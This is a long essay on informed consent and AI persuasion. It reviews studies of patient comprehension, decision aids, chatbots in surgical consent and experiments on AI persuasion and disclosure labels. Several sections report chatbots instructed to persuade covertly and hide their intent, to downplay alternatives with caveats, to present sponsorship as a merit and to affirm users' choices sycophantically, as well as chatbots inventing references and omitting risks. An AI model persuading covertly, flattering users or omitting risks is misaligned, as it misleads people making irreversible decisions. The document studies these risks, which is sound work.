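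NameDrop is a poor model of a decision like Helen's. The participants were filling in a paid survey about a site they had never heard of. They knew they could delete the account afterwards, and no court would have made them give up a kidney, so it was sensible to skip the terms. But real customers skip them too. Researchers who tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007 found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. A click on "I agree" is therefore almost no evidence that someone has read them, but these studies didn't measure how carefully people read before an operation or a pension transfer. They are relevant to grave decisions mainly when people accept a grave term with a routine click, as they might in an investment app's account agreement.

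### What patients take in

Patients have more at stake, and a professional usually explains the form to them. The best evidence comes from clinical trials, whose organisers normally have to obtain written consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what participants had understood. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) used stricter criteria and included only 14 studies, all of which tested knowledge with a questionnaire that other researchers could inspect. The table gives the pooled shares from the larger review and the lowest and highest results from the smaller one.

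| What participants had to understand | Pooled share who did | Range in the stricter review |
|---|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% | 63–100% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 54–96% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7–100% |
| Alternative treatment was available | 64.1% | under 70% (one study) |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 10–96% |

Participants did best on their rights and worst on how the trial worked. Almost half did not understand randomisation, which means that chance decides which treatment each person gets. Someone who misses this may think a doctor has picked the treatment that suits her best. For a patient like Helen, the rows on risks and alternatives matter most, and about a third of participants failed on each. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk.

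The ranges are so wide partly because the tests differed. One group in an Italian study could look up the answers in the consent form, and all of them knew the risks. In a Malian vaccine trial, only 7% of participants knew the side effects. Some researchers questioned people straight after the consent discussion, and others waited up to five years. A patient who has forgotten a risk after five years may have understood it when she agreed, which is when understanding matters. Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016), in *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?*, questioned 400 patients in Ankara on the third day after surgery, and only 25.7% knew the name of their operation. But a patient who doesn't remember the word "cholecystectomy" can still know that a surgeon removed her gallbladder.

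Good recall can overstate understanding. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* tested participants with eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. They got about 90% of the facts right, but only about 35% of participants made the inference, whether they had watched a video or read a form. One question is weak evidence, since it may just have been hard. Still, understanding an irreversible decision depends on inferences. For example, a patient may remember that the surgeon will remove most of her stomach without realizing that this is permanent.

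Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that patients in ordinary care understand even less than trial participants, because trial staff explain things more thoroughly. That is plausible, though trial participants also have more to learn, such as what a placebo is.

### Feeling informed

Many of these patients felt well informed. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review included a group of 105 people in Argentine rheumatology trials, of whom 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored at that level on a test. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they had understood what they were agreeing to. Yet for each part of the form, about 10% to 16% of their answers did not match the nurse's record, mostly because they left out something they had agreed to.

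Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and then asked them eight questions about it. On average, participants answered 6.8 questions correctly and rated their own understanding at 4.2 out of 5. But the correlation between rating and score was only 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people's confidence was only a weak indication of what they knew. The researchers recruited mostly graduates, through social media and personal contacts, and the participants had nothing at stake. Frightened patients might understand less, and might also judge their own understanding less accurately.

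One possible reason for the gap is that people count other people's knowledge as partly their own. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, cite research in which people rated their understanding of a subject more highly if they believed experts understood it, but only when they thought they had access to what the experts knew. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson regard this kind of reliance as a normal part of good decisions. But a chatbot seems like an expert anyone can reach at any hour. If the effect extends to chatbots, a patient with a phone may feel that she understands whatever it could explain to her, including things she has never asked about.

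### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, concluded from evidence of this kind that mandated disclosure rarely works, though the law depends on it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they examined rules that require one party to inform another so that the second can choose better. Examples include consent forms, loan documents, website terms and, more recently, labels on AI-generated content.

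They argued that such a rule works only if five steps all succeed. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, the doctor or company has to present it clearly, and the patient or customer has to read it, understand it and use it well. If each step independently went right 80% of the time, the rule would work in about a third of cases.

The amount of text makes this worse. One form can contain more than anyone can absorb, and even good forms add up. NameDrop's two documents together take between 42 and 71 minutes to read, so someone who joined ten such sites and read everything would need seven to twelve hours. Ben-Shahar and Schneider did not think that plain language would solve the problem, because subjects such as mortgages are complicated even when described in short words. They also thought that many people would rather have advice from someone they trust than study the data themselves.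 Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway, because these cost the state little and offend few people. The forms can then do harm by shielding the companies that issue them and by replacing rules that would protect people directly.

For website terms, this seems right. For medicine it is too pessimistic. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, which linked more information with greater awareness that taking part was voluntary and that other treatments existed. The reviewers also thought that there was a best amount of detail about side effects, beyond which patients were overburdened. And they noted that people who received more information and more time to reflect tended to consent less often. If patients ignored everything they were told, it is hard to see why that would happen. (It also gives anyone who wants a signature a reason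 to keep things brief.)

How far the argument undermines consent depends on what consent requires. If it requires substantial understanding, as in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense of informed consent, an unread form contributes nothing. If a fair opportunity to understand is enough, an unread form may suffice, provided that the person could realistically have read it, which rules out twelve hours of website terms.

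### Asking patients to explain it back

In teach-back, a doctor checks a patient's understanding before relying on her consent. The doctor explains the operation, asks the patient to describe it in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Helen's surgeon could have asked her what he could do if she regretted the operation in five years. He would have learned within a minute whether she thought someone could rebuild her stomach.

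There is encouraging but limited evidence that patients' understanding can be improved. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which comprehension improved with all three interventions that used teach-back (asking patients to explain the information in their own words) or a test with feedback, and with 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. In the proof-of-concept study *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, patients understood risks and benefits better, and visits did not become burdensomely longer. Few doctors seem to use teach-back routinely. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of junior hospital doctors routinely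 asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

Researchers have tested decision aids far more. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options for one particular decision, with their likely benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which of these matter to them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has published a series of reviews of decision aids. The latest, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, who faced 71 different decisions.

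| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret | no clear difference | 22 |

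Decision aids raised patients' knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100, which would be two or three more right answers on a test of 20 questions. They improved patients' understanding of risk more. If 30 patients in 100 had an accurate view of the risks under usual care, about 58 would have one with a decision aid. The reviewers had high certainty in both results and moderate certainty that more people made choices that fitted their values. Consultations in which patients used an aid took only a minute and a half longer. Regret did not change, but this doesn't count against the aids, because people can regret a choice that they understood.

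These trials refute the claim that ordinary patients can't learn what they need for a hard decision, but they don't refute everything Ben-Shahar and Schneider said. "Usual care" sometimes meant no information at all, which is easy to improve on. A decision aid also helps because it is designed for a single choice and patients use it just before they make that choice. Nobody could use one for every contract they sign in a year, so the problem of accumulation remains. If a law required teach-back for everything, patients would probably just learn to recite. The method makes most sense for the few decisions that people can't undo.

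### What language models can explain

Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote before language models could summarize contracts. A model can summarize NameDrop's 12,468 words in seconds, which removes the problem of reading time but leaves the person dependent on the summary.

Huang, August and Sundaram (2025), in *TermSight*, built a reading tool for terms of service. It divides each policy into passages, summarises each in one sentence, and uses colours to show how relevant the passage is and how it divides power between company and user. Readers can click through to the original wording or call up an explanation of a vague phrase, with a scenario of what it might mean in practice. The researchers had first watched 20 people struggle with the terms of services such as Reddit and Amazon. These readers wanted different things depending on how they planned to use the service, and often found that a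 company's own summaries used friendly language to hide unfavourable clauses. In a test with 20 people, participants found reading much easier with TermSight and were more willing to do it, though a reader can find a summary easy and still misunderstand the contract.

Doctors have also used models to simplify consent forms. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simplified forms from 15 American medical centres, lowering their reading level from a university student's to a fourteen-year-old's. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model also made the forms easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower. None of the studies of AI-edited forms that Koliou and colleagues discuss showed that patients understood more. Easier wording alone may not be enough. *The Definition of Placebo in the Informed Consent Forms of Clinical Trials* mentions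 a trial in which more readable forms did not improve comprehension, possibly because as many as 69% of participants sign without reading.

A model can also answer a patient's questions, as Helen's chatbot did. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent, 18 of which tested such answers. Doctors mostly rated the answers as accurate. In the largest test, ChatGPT answered 139 questions about spinal surgery, and 86% of the spinal surgeons who assessed the answers considered them satisfactory. But 31% of the answers were too general, and 1.3% contained serious medical errors. If Helen asked thirty questions over her three evenings, and each answer independently carried that 1.3% risk, she would have about a one-in-three chance of receiving at least one serious error.

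Nearly all these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the rate for a current chatbot is probably lower. In another of the studies, GPT-4 invented 37% of the references it gave. Omissions may be harder to eliminate, because a patient can't notice a risk that the answer leaves out. When researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about eye surgery and eye disease, both left out information on adverse events. AI-written leaflets about pain medicines had a more positive tone than the standard ones, which could make a material risk seem minor.

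Koliou and colleagues also warn that a language model should not supply its own estimate of a patient's risk, because patients cannot tell a figure that merely sounds right from one that somebody has checked. Instead, a validated statistical model can estimate the risk from the patient's records, and a language model can then explain the estimate.

### When the AI holds the conversation

A few researchers have let a chatbot take over part of the consent discussion. Dababneh and colleagues describe a Turkish randomised trial of consent to coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks significantly better than those who had the usual discussion with a doctor, though the two groups were about equally satisfied. This is the most relevant result of its kind because the researchers measured what patients had understood.

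Other trials measured doctors' impressions or patients' feelings, which are easier to measure than understanding. In Canada, men considering a vasectomy talked to ChatGPT before their appointment. Doctors rated these men's understanding at 8.8, against 6.7 for the others, and finished their consultations in under eight minutes instead of nearly eleven. Understanding matters most for decisions like a vasectomy, but these ratings were impressions, not test results. In a 2025 Chinese trial, patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied, but a patient can also be calm because she has missed a risk. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent*, Teasdale, Mills and Costello (2024) took 86 laypeople and medical staff through a simulated conversation about having their tonsils out. Afterwards, 71% felt sufficiently informed, but this measures only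 their confidence.

*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a more promising use. Researchers had GPT-4 summarise consent forms for cancer trials and write multiple-choice questions about them. More than 80% of readers said they understood better, but this is again self-reported. The questions, which agreed with human reviewers' judgments more than 85% of the time, could test whether the readers were right. The model made mistakes when it went beyond the source text, so someone would have to check its questions too.

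Allen, Levy and Wilkinson propose a procedure that begins and ends with a doctor. The doctor first talks to the patient about her goals and introduces the system. The patient then discusses the operation with the system at home, for as long as she likes. The system writes a report of her questions and worries and of anything she seems to have misunderstood. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about those points and confirms her consent. If Helen's surgeon had read such a report, he would have known about her worries and could not have accepted "I've read up on it" as an answer. The procedure depends on the doctor reading the report, and a busy doctor might file it unread.

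### Would people accept consent obtained by an AI?

Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, asked 376 people in the UK to judge the case of Robin, who needs a diseased gallbladder removed. Everyone read the same conversation about the operation, which GPT-4 had written. Some read that Robin had spoken to the surgeon, others to a junior doctor, and others to an app called Consent-GPT. In every version, Robin signed the form and the surgeon checked it before operating.

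Most participants thought that Robin had given valid consent in all three versions: 97.6% when the surgeon had held the conversation, 96.2% for the junior doctor and 87.6% for the app. They differed much more over whether they would have been satisfied in Robin's place. The figures were 96.8% for the surgeon, 93.1% for the junior doctor and only 59.5% for the app. Yet the humans had spoken to Robin for ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while the app had been available for two weeks. (The ten minutes were realistic. In an earlier survey of 550 UK surgeons, 49% said they completed consent discussions in that time or less.)

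Robin received the same information in every version, so these ratings can't measure how much Robin understood. Some participants gave other reasons. One thought a doctor might have noticed from Robin's body language that there were more questions to ask. Others found agreement with a machine less meaningful. Those are reasons to want a human present, but a hospital that used satisfaction scores to compare the app with its doctors would learn little about which explained the operation better.

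Participants did care whether Robin had been told about the risk. The researchers asked them to suppose that a known complication had occurred and to rate, from 0 to 100, how justified Robin would be in suing. If someone had mentioned the complication beforehand, the median rating was 10 for either doctor and 20 for the app. If nobody had, it was 75 for the surgeon, 71 for the junior doctor and 81 for the app.

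## How far can AI sway a decision, and do warnings weaken its influence?

A surgeon who asks Helen to explain her operation back to him can find out what she has understood, but not so easily why she wants it or whether a chatbot talked her into it. The invented patient who skipped a second opinion did so only because an AI persuader had made her too confident. Several teams have run large experiments on how far AI systems influence people's opinions, purchases and gifts, and on whether labels and warnings change that influence.

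### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

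To give the humans a better chance, the researchers let the debaters choose the topics and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all the humans except the ordinary online workers.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
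| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two studies, which involved 275 human persuaders, the AI systems shifted opinions by 13.9 points on average, and the researchers estimated that none of the humans exceeded that. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

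The AI systems seem to have won because they said more. They replied at once, with 294 words on average, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

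Participants were very bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A patient can therefore feel thoroughly informed after a persuader tells her a great deal, some of it false.

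Suppose an AI could raise a patient's confidence in an operation by the same 14 points, although agreement with a policy isn't a probability. In the earlier example, the patient no longer thought a second opinion was worthwhile once she put her chances above 0.9. If she started at 0.6, she would reach 0.74 and still want one. If she started at 0.8, she would reach 0.94 and go ahead without one. An effect of this size is therefore most dangerous to people already leaning towards the choice.

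### Gifts, books and shares

People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, so Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

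Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a situation closer to that of a clinic or investment firm with a product to sell. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000 titles. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books participants named as promoted that really were promoted, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

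| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
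| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The chat format made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large one. It then almost always praised the sponsored books, but the tactics that best predicted its success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A clinic's chatbot could do the same to Helen without saying anything false about her operation, just by describing surgery enthusiastically and diets and drugs flatly. By the time her surgeon discusses those alternatives, she may have stopped considering them.

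The researchers then offered participants a dollar in exchange for the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. People whom a chatbot had persuaded therefore seem to have valued their choice as much as the other participants did. Participants could choose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points. Salvi and colleagues call this modest, and most of those who had kept their book still did. But only about a third had kept it before, so learning who had influenced them changed the decision of roughly one in seven of them.

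An AI can also move people between options that are equally reasonable. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose shares that were about equally sound investments and assigned the AI a ranking to defend before each conversation. When the AI framed its arguments around the participant's own circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it gave the same evidence and recommendation without that framing. Many irreversible decisions also have several defensible answers, which makes it hard to prove afterwards that anyone received bad advice.

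### Following advice

The persuaders in these experiments were told to persuade, but most people who consult a chatbot use one that, as far as they know, has not been told to promote anything. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people reported that they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had only discussed their hobbies. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect a general readiness to try a suggestion, or to tell a researcher that one has.

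The researchers also looked at whether people were less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher. An AI rated how consequential each piece of advice was, how reversible it was, and how long it would take to carry out, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single stakes score. They found no reliable link between the score and whether people followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% reported following it.

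The study can't establish that people are no more careful with advice they can't undo, though that would be alarming if true. Its score combines reversibility with effort and importance. Participants mostly raised fairly minor problems, and the researchers left seven people with "very high" stakes off their chart because the group was too small. No one checked whether participants had done what they said they did. A filter also removed potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it, though this affected only 0.09% of the AI's messages.

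People don't follow whatever an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. This protects people when bad advice comes with bad reasons, but a capable model can usually find good-sounding ones. Some people also act before questioning the advice. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet in which one in five Americans who had followed an AI's financial advice acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question.

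### Why some experiments find almost nothing

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The average was £25.80 among those who had discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who had discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who had no advice. These differences could be due to chance. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as Hackenburg's.

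The AI had no instruction to raise money. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with people who had their own ideas, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. The participants seem to have influenced the AI more than it influenced them. An adviser like that won't impose a choice on Helen, but it won't challenge her choice either. If she is already leaning towards a decision, she may become sure of it because nobody disagreed with her.

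Covert persuasion by a chatbot had a tiny effect on voters' opinions in a field experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this means the covert persuasion shifted 1 voter in 100, while the open argument shifted 21 in 100.

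The secret persuader had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject. This explains only part of its weak effect, which rose only to 0.068 when Velez and colleagues adjusted for exposure. A passing remark in a conversation about something else also has little influence. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words in a typical secret conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

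The results depend heavily on what the AI was told to do. When told to persuade, it increased donations, sold books and changed opinions, while the adviser in the £97 experiment, which was not told to persuade, had no measurable effect. The setting also mattered, since fifteen minutes devoted to one topic did far more than two months of hints. Some outcomes are easier to shift than others. Most readers have no firm preference between two novels they haven't heard of, but people do seem to know how much of £97 they want to keep, because what participants said before the conversation strongly predicted what they decided after it. The AI's instructions may not explain all of the difference between the two donation experiments, though, because a guaranteed £1 is easier to give away than a share of £97.

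The bottleneck that Velez and colleagues found would not protect Helen. A political persuader has to wait for its topic to come up, but she raises the subject of surgery herself and talks about nothing else for three evenings. Her situation is much closer to the open argument. But she has far more reason to resist than someone filling in a survey, and she can talk to friends and doctors between sessions. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

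### How long the influence lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donors from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and the researchers detected no effect on how much they gave, whether they had spoken to an AI or a canvasser.

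This is reassuring for most purposes, but if a choice is irreversible, the influence only has to last until the person acts. A voter whose opinion drifts back has lost little, and a donor can decline the next request. But suppose the patient whose confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.94 had the operation that week. If her confidence faded as these opinions did, it would be back to about 0.82 by the following year. She would wish she had asked for a second opinion, but surgeons would already have removed most of her stomach.

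The influence can also last for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with their chatbot, which presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% remained. A patient who waits three weeks before deciding might still be under most of the influence, unless she hears from someone else in that time.

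### Whether people notice

In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the participants whom the chatbot was trying to persuade said they noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was pushing. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, the share who reported bias was 14.6%. The chatbot also sold fewer sponsored books, because it held back its strongest tactics, but it still sold them at nearly twice the rate of the search page.

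Voters in the field experiment rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company which manipulates its users risks losing them. That risk is a stronger deterrent for a company that needs its customers to return every day than for a clinic that sells each patient one operation, or a firm that handles each saver's pension transfer once.

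A chatbot's effect on people is also hard to judge from their opinions of it. Participants in the £97 experiment rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but gave no differently. In the experiment with shares, the personalised arguments swayed people without changing how correct or trustworthy they thought the AI was, even though they noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced. In Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), *The Bots of Persuasion*, 360 people discussed a charity with chatbots that had different personalities. They found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. A clinic that asked patients whether they trusted its chatbot, or felt pressured by it, would therefore learn little about whether it had swayed them. The patients' answers might even be the opposite of the truth,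 because participants in the £97 experiment tended to see an adviser who agreed with them as less manipulative.

### Labelling text as written by AI

One common proposal is to tell people when an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Those with an AI label were about as persuasive as those with no label (a difference of 0.11 points) or a human label (1.04 points, which could be chance), even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.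 Older participants were an exception, and responded somewhat less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label.

Earlier results conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were no less willing to use the advice. The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still change their minds. The change of mind is what matters for consent, and Gallegos and colleagues have more direct evidence of it, though they collected it in 2024 and attitudes to AI may have shifted since.

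Such a label unsurprisingly has little effect. An argument that consists mainly of facts doesn't obviously become weaker because software assembled them. The label also omits whether someone wanted the AI to reach that conclusion, which is what a reader would most need to know.

### Warning people about the motive

A sponsorship label supplies that information, but it didn't help much in the book experiment. Participants read in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them. Of those warned, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% of those not warned, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true fall could be around 12 points, but even that would be less than a third of the chatbot's influence, since it had raised sponsored choices about 41 points above chance. When participants learned the full story at the end, those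 who had seen the labels gave up their books as often as those who had not. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot was arguing. The label marked the book that the chatbot praised, but nothing marked the caveats it attached to all the others.

Another recent warning worked much better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed a political question with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Before the conversation, some of them read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. On average, reading it cut the change in people's views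 by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. In one of the experiments, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

If a warning halved the 14-point rise in the example, a patient who began at 0.8 would reach 0.87 and would still get a second opinion. A warning of a few sentences could therefore matter a great deal to someone near the threshold, though it would not change the decision of a patient who began at 0.85.

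This warning may have worked where the sponsorship label largely failed because it described the method, so people knew to watch for one-sided evidence. The label described only a commercial relationship, and shoppers see "Sponsored" dozens of times a day and may have learned to ignore it. The participants in the political experiments also had existing views to rely on, since the AI nearly always argued against what they already thought. Someone choosing among unfamiliar novels has no such view, and a patient who has just learned that an operation exists may not have one either. All of this is conjecture, because no one has yet tested the two warnings in the same setting. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently outside politics.

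An effective warning might also do harm if it leads patients to discount everything a chatbot says, including its accurate statements about risk. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad or just harder to persuade.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human advisers for two decades. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest, such as a commission that might bias an adviser, includes disclosure. Yet disclosure can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people who knew of an adviser's conflict still discounted the advice too little, and that advisers could become more biased after disclosing. Advisers felt morally free to exaggerate because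 they had given fair warning, and they also had a reason to do so, to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports further experiments on both motives.

In the book experiment, the chatbots argued in almost the same way whether or not their products carried a sponsorship label, as might be expected of an AI, which has no conscience to ease. But when there was a label, they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

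Other research suggests when disclosure might help. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, an experiment about guessing the value of jars of coins, found that mandatory disclosure can make biased advice worse. It suggests that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients and have reputations to protect. Reputation offers little protection when people make a decision only once, because few clients return to punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure succeeds in laboratories mostly when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors' biases are usually unintentional, so patients have no deliberate lies to guard against. This may also explain the results with AI, since Orchinik and Rand's warning explicitly mentioned manipulation, while a "Sponsored" label does not imply any wrongdoing.

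Disclosures in real medical practice have had mixed results. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021) reports a randomised field experiment in which letters about doctors' financial ties to industry informed patients. But it concludes that disclosure is not a panacea if the aim is for patients to allow for a doctor's bias when they make decisions.

Bias can also come from training. Surgeons tend to favour surgery, and some tell their patients so. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied men with localised prostate cancer, which has several effective treatments. According to Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centres, they analysed 219 transcripts of consultations at four US veterans' hospitals. Sah, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Paradox of Disclosure* (2016),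 says that men whose surgeons admitted the bias were considerably more likely to have surgery than men whose surgeons did not. These men also reported more trust. They seem to have taken the admission as a sign of honesty or expertise, when it should have made them cautious.

The surgeons who disclosed their bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so we can't tell from the consultations alone whether the disclosure or the stronger recommendation swayed the patients. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which men watched a video of an actor playing a surgeon, and only some of them heard him admit to the bias (Medical Xpress, 2016). The men who heard the admission were more likely to choose surgery and trusted his expertise more. The rest of the video was identical, so the admission must have caused these differences.

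### Choices that people could not undo

Those prostate operations are the only serious irreversible choices in this research, and they did not involve AI. The researchers observed them without assigning anyone to hear a disclosure, and the men in the randomised part only watched a video. None of the AI experiments measured a serious irreversible choice; their participants rated policies, ranked shares, picked a novel or gave away part of a bonus. A donor can't get a pound back, but losing it has little effect on her. Luettgau and colleagues included reversibility in their score for the stakes, but relied on what people said they had done.

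Serious decisions might be harder to influence because people think about them for longer, or easier because frightened people want someone to tell them what to do. Researchers can't ethically test this by assigning patients to an AI that tries to talk them into surgery, but they could more easily test the protections. A hospital whose patients already consult chatbots could give a random half of them a warning like Orchinik and Rand's, and record how many in each group asked for a second opinion and how many went ahead.

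## When does persuasion make consent unfree?

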